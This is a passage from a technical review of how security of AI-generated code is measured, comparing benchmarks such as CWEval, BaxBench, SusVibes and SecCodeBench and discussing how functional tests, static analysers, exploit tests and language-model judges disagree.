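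Other researchers use the conditional rate as a standalone measure. *DeepGuard* (2026) uses a version of it to judge how well a model's security carries over to new tasks. The paper criticises an older measure, the share of compilable programs that are secure, for rewarding trivial or incorrect code. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) also proposes measuring security failures among functionally correct programs. Publishing both func@1 and func-sec@1 is good practice because readers can calculate the gap and the overall conditional rate from them.

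### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

Vulnerability rates differ widely between weaknesses, which an average over 119 tasks does not show. In Cannavale and colleagues' results, every working program that the 12 models wrote for the log injection tasks was vulnerable, and for response splitting the rate was at least 98%. Santos de Moura and colleagues found near-maximum rates for both weaknesses in almost every model. The main exception was GPT-5, which avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, an improvement that GPT-5.6 Sol only partly kept.

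The response-splitting programs usually check the type of header carefully and then store the value unchanged. The fix is a single step that removes line breaks, so the models can presumably write it, but they seem not to recognise that the task calls for it.

These two weaknesses account for at least ten of the 119 tasks, one for each language. A model that wrote working but vulnerable code for those ten and secure code for everything else would have a gap of about 8 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap is only 3.5 points, so for many of those tasks it must have either written secure programs or failed the functional tests.

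Other weaknesses became less common. Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses, declined in every family. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in someone else's browser, disappeared from the newest OpenAI flagship's working programs but remained in all of Qwen's.

Newer models also brought back weaknesses that their predecessors had avoided. In one task, the model must write a function that searches a text for a pattern. Earlier models used a plain text search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small language for describing text. Some regular expressions take an enormous amount of time on certain texts, so an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the server. A functional suite is unlikely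 to penalise this change, since ordinary searches still give the right answer.

Out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the end of its data, showed a similar pattern. In Cannavale and colleagues' study, none of the working programs from GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had this flaw on the relevant tasks, but all of those from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They attribute this to the newer models' more elaborate handling of memory. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that the flaw returned in OpenAI's newest models. They warn that the results for several weaknesses come from only one or two tasks, so a jump from 0% to 100% may reflect how a model usually solves one problem.

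### Differences between languages

Many websites give each user who logs in a signed token and check its signature on every later request. The program should accept only the signing method the site has chosen. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs for this kind of task were vulnerable, compared with 4% in Python. The vulnerable programs they inspected checked the signature but accepted any signing method from a family of methods. The Python library requires the programmer to specify a method before it will read a token, so almost every Python program specified one.

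Python does much worse when a program has to read data in YAML, a format for settings and other structured information. An unsafe YAML reader can run commands contained in the data. 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable, compared with none of the JavaScript programs. The JavaScript reader is safe by default. In Python, the prompt imports an unsafe reader, and about four in five programs used it.

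A prompt can affect the security of the generated code even if it doesn't mention security. In tasks that ask for a program to unpack an archive, the C and C++ prompts include an example that lacks the necessary check on file paths, and the models copied it. This is fair to the models, since real projects contain unsafe examples too, but the measured rate depends partly on what the benchmark's designers put in the prompts.

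Excluding its special memory tasks, C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate for 27 of the 32 models. One reason is that C programmers must write protections that other languages supply. Making text safe to display on a web page takes one function call in Python or Go, but in C the model has to write the function first.

### Does passing the functional suite predict security?

A 30% vulnerability rate among programs that pass the functional suite doesn't show whether a pass lowers the odds of a flaw. A pass does so only if vulnerable programs pass less often than secure ones. Checking this requires a two-by-two table that counts secure and vulnerable programs among both those that pass and those that fail.

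Experiments that attack only passing programs can't supply this table. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web applications, works this way. Another benchmark, SeCodePLT, divides working programs into secure and insecure but puts all failing programs in one group. The gap and the conditional rate have the same limitation, because *p* and *b* count only programs that pass the functional suite. CWEval records a security verdict for failing programs too, and Cannavale and colleagues released their execution logs, so other researchers could count those verdicts.

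Al Mamun and Uddin publish the missing number. For each model they give the share of programs that pass the functional suite, the share that pass the security test, and the share that pass both. The rest of the table follows by subtraction. For Google's Gemma 4, with five programs per task and no security instruction, it looks like this:

| Share of all programs | Passes the security test | Fails the security test | Total |
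|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the functional suite | 49.9% | 21.0% | 70.9% |
| Fails the functional suite | 2.4% | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| Total | 52.3% | 47.7% | 100% |

About 70% of the programs that pass the functional suite also pass the security test, compared with 8% of those that fail the functional suite. The suite therefore appears to be an excellent security filter. Discarding the programs that fail the suite lowers the share that fail the security test from 48% to 30%.

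A study of hardware designs gives a very different picture. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, asked five models to write code that describes parts of computer chips. They took 98 designs from open-source chip projects and set each one in four hardware languages. The descriptions leave out security requirements, as real ones often do. In OpenTitan, one of the projects they used, a separate configuration file lists all 283 of the security measures they counted, and none appears only in the functional description. Applying the same subtraction to both studies gives:

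| Study | Model | Share of working programs that pass the security test | Share of failing programs that pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96% | 0% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | GPT-OSS 20B | 72% | 5% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 71% | 14% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Gemma 4 | 70% | 8% |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40% | 18% |
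| Yang and colleagues | MiMo v2.5 Pro | 33% | 15% |
| Yang and colleagues | MiniMax M3 | 20% | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues | GLM 5.2 | 19% | 14% |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11% | 23% |

For MiniMax M3, passing the functional suite was almost unrelated to security. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, programs that failed the functional suite were twice as likely to pass the security test as programs that passed the suite, but the direction of this difference varied by language. In Python, 38% of the programs that failed the functional suite passed the security test, compared with 10% of those that passed the suite. In VHDL, an older hardware language, the figures were 4% and 13%.

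*DualGauge* (2025), another benchmark that tests both functionality and security, has results between these extremes. For the small model Qwen2.5 7B, 20% of the programs that passed the functional tests were secure, compared with 11% of those that failed them.

Scores for several attempts at once look similar but can't be broken down in this way. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, report CWEval scores for sets of ten programs. A set counts towards the functional score if any program in it works, and towards the security score if any program in it resists the attack. They point out that these may be different programs. Subtracting such scores therefore doesn't give the number of programs that are broken but secure.

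### How security tests treat broken programs

The strong association on CWEval is weaker evidence than it looks, because a broken program can fail a security test without being open to attack. Peng and colleagues explain that their security tests check outputs as well as looking for harmful effects. A program that crashes at once or returns the wrong value can fail the security test for the same reason it fails the functional suite. Claude Sonnet 5.5's results fit this explanation. 81.2% of its programs passed the security test and the same share passed both, so no broken program passed the security test.

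The exploit test for the log function has the same property. It requires exactly one line, so a function that opens the log and writes nothing fails, even though nobody has forged an entry. If the test required at most one line, that function would pass, and the result for every working function would stay the same. Two tests that are equally good for working code can therefore give opposite results for broken code, and running both tests on CWEval's reference programs would not reveal the difference.

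Yang and colleagues count any hardware design that fails to compile as failing both the functional and the security test. This rule alone increases the measured association between function and security. It may also explain why DeepSeek's results differ between Python and VHDL, if more of its VHDL designs failed to compile.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, write that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. Yet they kept only tasks on which the original project, with the code still missing, failed both the functional and the security tests. The two statements may refer to different kinds of broken program. An empty function that compiles gives an attacker nothing to exploit, but a project with missing code may not start, which the test counts as a failure.

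Tools that examine code without running it tend to rate broken code as secure, because code that does nothing useful may also contain nothing they recognise as dangerous. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested several methods for making models write safer code. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs were labelled secure but did not function. For SafeCoder, the analysis tool CodeQL rated 65% of the programs secure, but only 3% were both secure and functional by the study's stricter standard. A two-by-two table of functionality and security built from such labels could make broken code look safer than working code.

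Some programs fail the functional suite because of a defence that does block attacks. In Al Mamun and Uddin's header example, a version of Qwen3-Coder given extra security information wrote a program that accepted only a single language code, such as "en-US", as a preferred language. This blocked line breaks but also rejected ordinary lists of languages, so the program passed the security test and failed the functional suite. Four of the model's five programs failed in this way. An empty program would fall in the same cell of the table, even though its author did nothing about security.

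To separate these cases, a security test needs at least three verdicts: the attack succeeded, the program blocked the attack, or the program never ran far enough for the attack to matter. Only programs that receive one of the first two verdicts provide evidence about whether functional correctness and security occur together.

The tables also combine tasks of different difficulty, which can create an association by itself, just as mixing careful and careless programmers can. If programs that models write for easy tasks are more likely to work and more likely to be secure, the two properties will be correlated across the benchmark even if they are unrelated within each task.

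A fair comparison would therefore compare passing and failing programs for the same task. Santos de Moura and colleagues have 100 programs per task and two verdicts on each, which is enough to do this on many tasks. It is harder on others because few programs fail. Peng and colleagues deliberately wrote clear, simple task descriptions for CWEval so that models would usually pass the functional suite. On the log injection tasks, nearly every program that passes is vulnerable, so a pass there can't be good evidence of security, whatever the failing programs look like.

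## Experiments on whole applications and real repositories

A CWEval task takes about ten lines of code, and the prompt contains little besides the function the model has to finish. People now ask AI agents, which are models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop, to build whole web services or add features to large projects. Several teams have run functional and security tests on code of this size, and at least half of the working programs were usually vulnerable. That is far worse than the best recent results on CWEval, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their tasks.

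### Web backends written from scratch

The backend of a web application is the server program that answers requests from users' browsers and phones. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write 28 backends in each of 14 web frameworks, which are libraries that handle the routine work of receiving requests. This gave 392 tasks in six programming languages. For each task, the model gets a description in words and a specification of the endpoints, the addresses that accept requests, and must write the program from scratch.

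Because the specification fixes the format of requests and responses, the same tests can work for every framework. The functional tests send ordinary requests to the running program and check the responses. If the program passes, exploits written by security experts attack it through the same endpoints. For a backend that stores users' files, a functional test would upload a file and download it again. An exploit might request `../../secrets.txt`, where `../../` means "go up two folders", and check whether the program returns something from outside the user's folder.

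On average, the exploits worked on about half of the programs that passed the functional tests. The true share of vulnerable programs on these tasks may be higher, since other attacks might have worked on some of the rest. Vero and colleagues also found a trade-off between security and functional correctness, because security requirements make a backend harder to write and functional errors more likely.

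The paper's scores come from models of early 2025. An undated copy of the *BaxBench* website reports that 62% of the best model's programs were incorrect or vulnerable, so 38% passed both kinds of test. These figures do not describe current models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, adds that many systems fail to produce a backend that runs. When such failures are common, few programs reach the security test, and those that do probably come from the easier tasks.

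### How SusVibes turns old mistakes into new tasks

Most professional programming adds to existing code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from features of real Python projects that human programmers had once written insecurely. "Vibe coding" means telling an agent what you want and hardly looking at the code it writes.

One of the tasks comes from Buildbot, a tool that automatically builds and tests software. After a user logs in, Buildbot's web interface redirects the browser to another page by putting that page's address in an HTTP header. An early version copied the address without removing line breaks. Nearly every model left this same flaw, called response splitting, in its CWEval programs. Buildbot's developers later fixed it by cutting the address off at the first line break.

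To make a task from such a repair, Zhao and colleagues start with the version just before it, which still has the flaw. One AI agent deletes the whole redirect feature. A second, instructed not to mention security, writes a request for the feature in the style of a user reporting that something is missing. A third compares the request with the developers' repaired code, line by line. If any of that code does more than the request calls for, the process starts again with a larger deletion. The agent under test receives the project without the feature, along with the request.

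Both sets of tests come from the project's own developers. The functional tests are those the project had before the repair, and the security tests are those the developers added along with it. On average, a task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. Zhao and colleagues ran them on three versions of each project and kept a task only if the results were as follows:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
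|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Feature as people first wrote it, with the flaw | pass | fail |
| Feature after the developers' repair | pass | pass |

The middle row shows that the flawed human code passed its project's functional tests in all 186 tasks. We can't use this to estimate how often a project's tests miss a security flaw, because Zhao and colleagues discarded every case where the tests had caught the flaw. It also limits what we can conclude from SusVibes about functional testing in general, because every feature has at least one vulnerable version that is certain to pass.

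The 186 tasks came from about 20,000 recorded repairs. About 2,000 of those were in Python projects, and about 450 of these suited current Python versions and included changes to the tests. Setting up the projects and running the tests cut the number to 200. Five software engineers then read the security tests to check whether the tests would accept a secure solution that differed from the developers' own. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original code and that another 44% might reject an unusual but secure solution. The 186 tasks left after they revised the tests cover 100 projects and 79 types of weakness.

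### What the agents wrote

Zhao and colleagues combined four models with three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the loop. Each of the 12 combinations made one attempt per task. The results for SWE-agent, one of the frameworks, were:

| Model | Pass the functional tests | Pass both kinds of test | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
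| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent solved the most tasks, but 84 of its 106 working solutions (79.3%) failed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved far fewer tasks but had slightly more solutions that passed both the functional and the security tests. Across all 12 combinations of model and agent, 76% of the working solutions were vulnerable.

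Models that solve different tasks are hard to compare on this last measure, because the weaker model may be solving only the easy ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the four models on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of secure solutions, at 30%, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest, at 18%. The ranking is based on few tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 with any framework.

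Many of the failures resemble the small single-function examples. In the Buildbot task, Claude 4 Sonnet copied the redirect address into the header without removing line breaks. Another task was to write the part of Django, a popular web framework, that checks passwords. If an account has no usable password, the developers' version still runs a dummy comparison so that the response takes as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker could tell from the response time that the account exists, much as in the repaired login function.

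In a third case, the agent had to rebuild the code that remembers who is logged in. The new code recorded when each session began and how long a session may last, but never checked whether a session had expired. An attacker with a months-old copy of someone's login cookie could still use it. Ordinary users would have no reason to report the problem, since the site works for them and they don't have to log in again.

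### Security hints

Every task came with a general reminder to "follow best security practices", although the feature request itself didn't mention security. Prompts that left security out entirely therefore can't explain these results.

Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints on Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent. In one condition, the agent read a list of weakness types, picked those most relevant to the task and took them into account while writing the code. In the other, the prompt named the exact type of weakness the hidden tests checked for.

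| Prompt | Working solutions | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 79% |
| Agent picks the weaknesses | 93 | 27 | 71% |
| Prompt names the weakness | 103 | 28 | 73% |

The hints added only five or six secure solutions out of 186 tasks, and with a single attempt per task, some of that gain could be chance. When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task. Even for its secure solutions, the list included the right weakness only two thirds of the time.

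The last row is more surprising, because the agent was given the name of the weakness and still left it in 75 of its 103 working solutions. A label such as "information exposure" gives the type of mistake but not where in the project it could arise, and finding that place is most of the difficulty in the Django task.

### Runs with newer models

Endor Labs has run SusVibes on newer models throughout 2026. The company sells security tools for AI-written code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such code is insecure. Its figures can be partly checked against those of Zhao and colleagues, because both teams tested Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports similar but slightly lower figures, with 55.3% of solutions working and 7.8% both working and secure, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 57.0% and 11.8%.

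The newest results are from September 2026. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports them for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Together with some older entries from the company's leaderboard, they show this development:

| Framework and model | Pass the functional tests | Pass both | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
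| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Security has clearly improved. The share of working solutions with the flaw fell from 86% with Claude 4 Sonnet to 57% with Fable 5.1, so Zhao and colleagues' 79.3% no longer describes the best agents. But the improvement did not come only from better functional scores. With the same framework, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 solved exactly the same share of tasks, yet GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as many secure solutions.

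These runs can't establish Haynes's conclusion that a passing test suite "tells you nothing about security". Endor Labs gives no separate security results for solutions that fail the functional tests, and Zhao and colleagues had selected flaws that the functional tests were known to miss.

Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, but the functional tests did not show which ones. Haynes estimates that reading all 156 would cost about $7,800 in engineers' time, compared with $672 for generating the code.

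One of the 67 shows that the order of two steps can make the difference between secure and vulnerable code. When an old version of the Vyper compiler copied a list onto itself, it stored the new length before copying the contents, so later checks that an item lay within the list could pass when they should have failed. The repair stores the length afterwards. According to Haynes, someone could swap the two steps back and every functional test in the project would still pass.

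### Solutions that a model remembers

The developers' repairs are public, and most of them are years old, so contamination is a serious risk. According to Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Endor Labs uses software to flag suspicious solutions, such as those that reproduce long comments from the real repair or cite a vulnerability number that appears nowhere in the project. A language model then classifies each flagged solution, and the company counts confirmed copies as failures.

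Copying raised some scores substantially. Opus 5 passed both kinds of test on 46.4% of tasks with copied solutions included and 32.4% without them. About three quarters of its copied working solutions were secure, compared with 44% of its other working solutions. Memory therefore makes a model look safer than it would be on a feature nobody has written before. Excluding copied solutions overcorrects somewhat, because a model that remembered a solution might have succeeded without it.

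Compagna also describes tasks that Endor Labs leaves out of the score because their security tests depend on details that nobody could reasonably guess. The company uses the earlier set of 200 tasks, from before Zhao and colleagues' engineers revised the tests. Its published percentages correspond to 179 scored tasks.

Scores depend on the framework as well as the model. Fable 5.0 passed both kinds of test on 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code, where several attempts ran out of time. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports 29% for the same model in Cursor. A difference of a few points between two models therefore does not show that one knows more about security than the other.

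### The Kabanov study

In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov, of the research organisation The Weather Report, published a study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Checkmarx, a security company, initiated and paid for the study. According to the study's acknowledgements, as cited on Checkmarx's page about it, also titled *The Weather Report*, Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. Kabanov reran two existing benchmarks, SusVibes and CyberSecEval, the second of which uses short pieces of code.

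The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time. Sources disagree about what the other headline figure, 24% to 36%, measures. Checkmarx presents it as the share of *working* code that was secure. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, a trade-press account, presents it as the share of *all* answers that were both working and secure. If Lagonsin is right, up to 43% of a model's working code could have been secure (36% divided by 83%). On either reading, most working answers contained the weakness the task was designed to expose.

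The same four models score lower on Endor Labs' leaderboard, where 14.5% to 24.0% of their solutions both work and are secure. Some of the difference could be because Endor Labs removes solutions the models remembered, and some because Kabanov includes the shorter tasks.

Kabanov also tried several ways to improve the results. According to Lagonsin, a general instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Structured steps helped more. When a model had to write a threat model before the code, the share of answers that were working and secure rose to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

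In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model described the right defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that naming the weakness helps only a little. It also suggests that the models don't merely lack the relevant knowledge.

### Other benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities

SusVibes starts from the version of a project just before a flaw was repaired, which may be years after it was introduced. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *SecureVibeBench* that the surrounding code may have changed a great deal in between, so the agent doesn't face the situation in which a person made the mistake. They searched the histories of C and C++ projects for the exact change that introduced each flaw. They ran an input known to trigger the flaw on the versions before and after each candidate change, and accepted the change if only the later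 version failed. They began with 4,993 vulnerabilities and ended with 105 tasks, all about errors in handling memory.

Chen and colleagues use the original human change, including its flaw, as the functional oracle. They count an agent's solution as correct if it behaves the same way as that change on all the project's tests, which average 434 per task. The flawed human version therefore passes by definition, so its passing is weaker evidence about the project's tests than the check in SusVibes. To test security, they run the input that triggers the flaw and then scan the new code for other problems with Semgrep, a static analysis tool. They label solutions with new Semgrep warnings "suspicious" instead of vulnerable, because such tools raise false alarms.

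The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a correct solution with neither the flaw nor a warning on 23.8% of tasks. SecureAgentBench, which some papers list separately, appears to be the same benchmark under an earlier title, since the authors, number of tasks and average solution length all match. SecRepoBench, as Chen and colleagues describe it, also uses real projects but is narrower, because the model only fills a gap in one function, where developers repaired a flaw.

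Wu and colleagues cover more languages and also vary how much code an agent has to write. They made three tasks from each of 150 vulnerabilities. The agent fills in the affected functions (155 missing lines on average), writes the affected files (1,782 lines), or rebuilds a large part of the project (4,120 lines). The instructions never mention security. Six agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1%.

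| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | Security oracle | Types of weakness | Best joint rate in the original results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | backends described for the benchmark | exploits written by experts | 13 | 38% |
| SusVibes | Python features that people first wrote with a flaw | tests that came with the repair, revised by engineers | 79 | 12.9% |
| SecureVibeBench | changes that introduced memory errors in C and C++ projects | an input that triggers the flaw, plus a static scan | 11 | 23.8% |
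| Wu and colleagues' benchmark | public vulnerabilities, and Java cases from companies' own code | attacks on the running program | 24 | 25.1% |

The researchers tested different generations of models, so the last column can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The joint rate also combines functional and security failures, so an agent that can't get the code to run scores as badly as one that writes working code with a vulnerability.

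### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both kinds of experiment. Its functionality-security gap was 13 percentage points in Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests on CWEval and 47.5 points in Endor Labs' runs of SusVibes. Because the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tasks and the way each team tested them.

The largest influence is probably that the tasks were selected from past human failures. Every SusVibes task concerns a feature that at least one programmer got wrong, with a mistake that the project's tests missed and that mattered enough for somebody to fix. Most features are not like that, because many handle nothing an attacker could use, and for others the obvious solution is also safe.

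An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 2% of the features in ordinary projects resemble SusVibes tasks, and an agent leaves a vulnerability in 57% of those and in 3% of all other features. Its overall rate is then 0.02 × 57% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 4%. Nobody knows the real values, but 57% is much too high as an estimate for ordinary code. Zhao and colleagues write that users who accept code after it passes functional tests will get a vulnerability around 80% of the time, but that holds only for requests like the ones in the benchmark.

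Selection also biases the comparison with human programmers. The original programmers failed on every one of these tasks by construction, so an agent that avoids the flaw in 43% of its working solutions has not been shown to do better than people. Other programmers given the same requests would surely not all repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark to make comparisons with people fairer, and restoring the original situation helps, but their tasks also include only the occasions when a person failed. A fair test would need programmers to write the same features from scratch.

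Testing for one known flaw, by contrast, makes the measured rate of insecure solutions too low for the code in the benchmark. About 92% of SusVibes tasks target a single type of weakness. An agent's solution is typically about 175 lines long, the average length of the developers' own version, and any of those lines could contain a different mistake that the hidden tests don't look for. The solution would still count as secure. Chen and colleagues try to catch such mistakes with a static scan, and BaxBench reduces the problem by running exploits for several weaknesses. Security tests that reject sound but unusual solutions push the rate up, so both Zhao and colleagues and Endor Labs took steps to remove them.

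A large project can help an agent because it may contain the information that a secure solution depends on. Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home, once let anyone on the network read its error log because it served the file through a route that skipped the login check. Compagna describes how Fable 5.1 read the project's code for serving files, found that such routes bypass the check, and wrote a version that requires a login. CWEval does not test whether a model can use surrounding code in this way. A project's size can also make the relevant fact hard to find, since Home Assistant has a quarter of a million lines of code.

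Wu and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on whether the size of the job affects security, because it holds the flaw constant. Giving the agent more to write lowered the share of tasks it completed but did not make its code less secure. Size therefore seems a poor explanation for the high rates of insecure code on repositories. However, the agents were inconsistent, and even the best one wrote working and secure code at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. An agent that succeeded on 25% of tasks would succeed at all three sizes for 25% of the vulnerabilities if size never mattered, and for about 1.6% if success at one size had no bearing on success at another. In SusVibes, only 2 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 19 working solutions were secure when the developers' version changed more than one file, compared with 20 of 87 when it changed only one. This suggests that context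 may have an effect, but 19 solutions are too few to establish it.

Several smaller choices add to the differences. Wu and colleagues favoured public vulnerabilities with large repairs in large projects, whereas Chen and colleagues removed the most complicated cases. SusVibes includes a reminder about security, so its rates may be slightly too low for users who never mention security. Memorised repairs also lower the measured rate unless researchers remove them, as Endor Labs does. None of these looks large enough to cancel the effect of choosing tasks where people had already failed.

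## Comparisons of security oracles with one another

The experiments on applications and repositories used different security oracles. If one oracle misses more flaws than another, two studies can report different vulnerability rates for equally secure code.

Security oracles can differ widely in their results on the same code. In 2022 Mohammed Latif Siddiq and Joanna Santos published SecurityEval, a set of 130 Python prompts, each built around a type of weakness. GitHub Copilot wrote a program for each prompt. The analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 of the programs (18.46%), while manual inspection found it in 96 (73.84%). The manual count isn't ground truth either, because an inspector who knows which weakness to expect may count a missing safeguard that no attacker could exploit.

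### Static analysers

The simplest static analysers search code for patterns, such as a call to the C function `strcat`, which can write past the end of a block of memory. More complex tools, including CodeQL, follow data through the program. Their rules list sources (places where an outsider's data enters, such as a web request), sinks (operations where that data could do harm, such as writing to a log) and steps that make the data safe. These tools report a flaw when they find a path from a source to a sink without such a step.

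Such a tool can miss the flaw in `log_message` because nothing in the function's three lines shows that its parameter, `msg`, contains a user's text. A rule that starts from web requests would probably accept the function on its own and report it only once someone adds the code that passes in that text. Benchmarks made of short functions may therefore understate how well these tools work on complete programs. For a similar reason, the tool may raise a false alarm when a programmer removes line breaks with a custom loop that isn't on its list of safe steps.

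### Four oracles on the same Python code

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* tested three methods for making models write safer code. Besides SafeCoder, it tested SVEN, which steers a model with a learned prefix, and PromSec, which repairs a program and rewrites the prompt in a loop until a static analyser finds no more weaknesses or the attempts run out. It used four oracles to assess the results: CodeQL, the Python scanner Bandit, the language model GPT-4o, and unit tests that check function and security together.

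| Share of outputs judged secure | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o | Unit tests (secure and functional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% |

The study concludes that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times, but that ratio does not measure how often CodeQL misses a vulnerability. Of the programs expected from SafeCoder's model, 26.6% were never produced, 37.0% did not run, 33.4% ran but failed a test, and 3.0% passed. CodeQL raised a warning about only 8.7%, so it must have accepted at least 24.7% that ran but failed a test. It is unclear how many of those were vulnerable, because the tests check function as well as security. Much of the remaining gap comes from programs that CodeQL accepted although they don't work.

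When almost every program fails, similar totals are weak evidence that two oracles agree about individual programs. GPT-4o looks far more accurate than the scanners because its totals are close to those of the tests. For SafeCoder, though, the tests give 3.0% and GPT-4o gives 10.1%, so a judge that rejected every program would be closer to the tests, at 0%.

The study also gives "consensus" rates, which are supposed to count only programs that all four oracles accept. The rates for SafeCoder, SVEN and PromSec can't be right, because they are higher than the pass rates for the unit tests, which are one of the four oracles. SafeCoder's consensus rate is 10.2%, for example, but only 3.0% of its programs passed the unit tests. The separate rates for each oracle are therefore safer to use.

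One experiment suggests that a static analysis score can improve when it should get worse. When the researchers reversed the security advice in PromSec's prompts, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", the share of code that CodeQL accepted rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. PromSec searches for code without warnings, much as GenProg searched for patches that passed a test suite, and code that does very little can easily have no warnings.

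### Exploit tests

Running the program avoids some of these problems, but somebody has to choose the attacks.

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 98 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal code. A program must first pass functional tests, with up to three chances to repair it after an error. Most tasks then use exploit tests, which security experts wrote and then reviewed twice.

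One task involves a Go function that measures how quickly another computer responds. The flawed version builds a text command for the system's `ping` program, with the user-supplied address in single quotation marks. An attacker who ends the quotation early can add their own command. The security suite makes eight attempts to create a file with a random name, and the test fails if the file appears.

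Seven of the eight attacks can't work on the flawed code. They use semicolons, pipes, line breaks and other special characters but no single quotes, so the system treats each one as part of the address. Only the eighth attack closes the quotation. A suite with only the first seven tests would look thorough but accept the vulnerable program every time.

Even the eighth attack depends on the test environment. It joins the two commands with `&&`, which runs the second only if the first succeeds. The benchmark's functional tests allow for `ping` failing in that environment. If `ping` did fail, the file would never appear and the flawed function would pass all eight security tests.

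The suite may also accept an incomplete repair. A programmer can block all eight attacks by giving the address directly to `ping` instead of building a text command. But `ping` reads an address that starts with a hyphen as an option, so a user could still change how the program behaves, and no test tries this. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that code that passes their tests may still be exploitable through inputs the tests do not use.

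The survey *SoK* contrasts the two kinds of oracle more sharply. It describes a static label as "a property of the checker" and a passed exploit test as a property of the code itself. This is convincing for a *failed* exploit test, because the attack has been seen to succeed, but a pass also depends on the checker, as the seven useless attacks show. The survey's preference for exploit tests is still well founded, and it finds that most benchmarks still rely on static checks of single functions for a single type of weakness.

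### Language models as judges

Some flaws have no obvious exploit test. Data encrypted with an outdated method looks like any other encrypted data, and breaking the encryption might take a specialist weeks. For weak cryptography, passwords written into the code and information leaks, Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore use the majority verdict of several language models that read the program. They use this method only for some of the Java tasks.

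Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of flaws. The majority misses 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, if their misses are independent, but still 20% if all three miss the same flaws. The second case is plausible because model families from different companies leave out the same safeguards when they write code.

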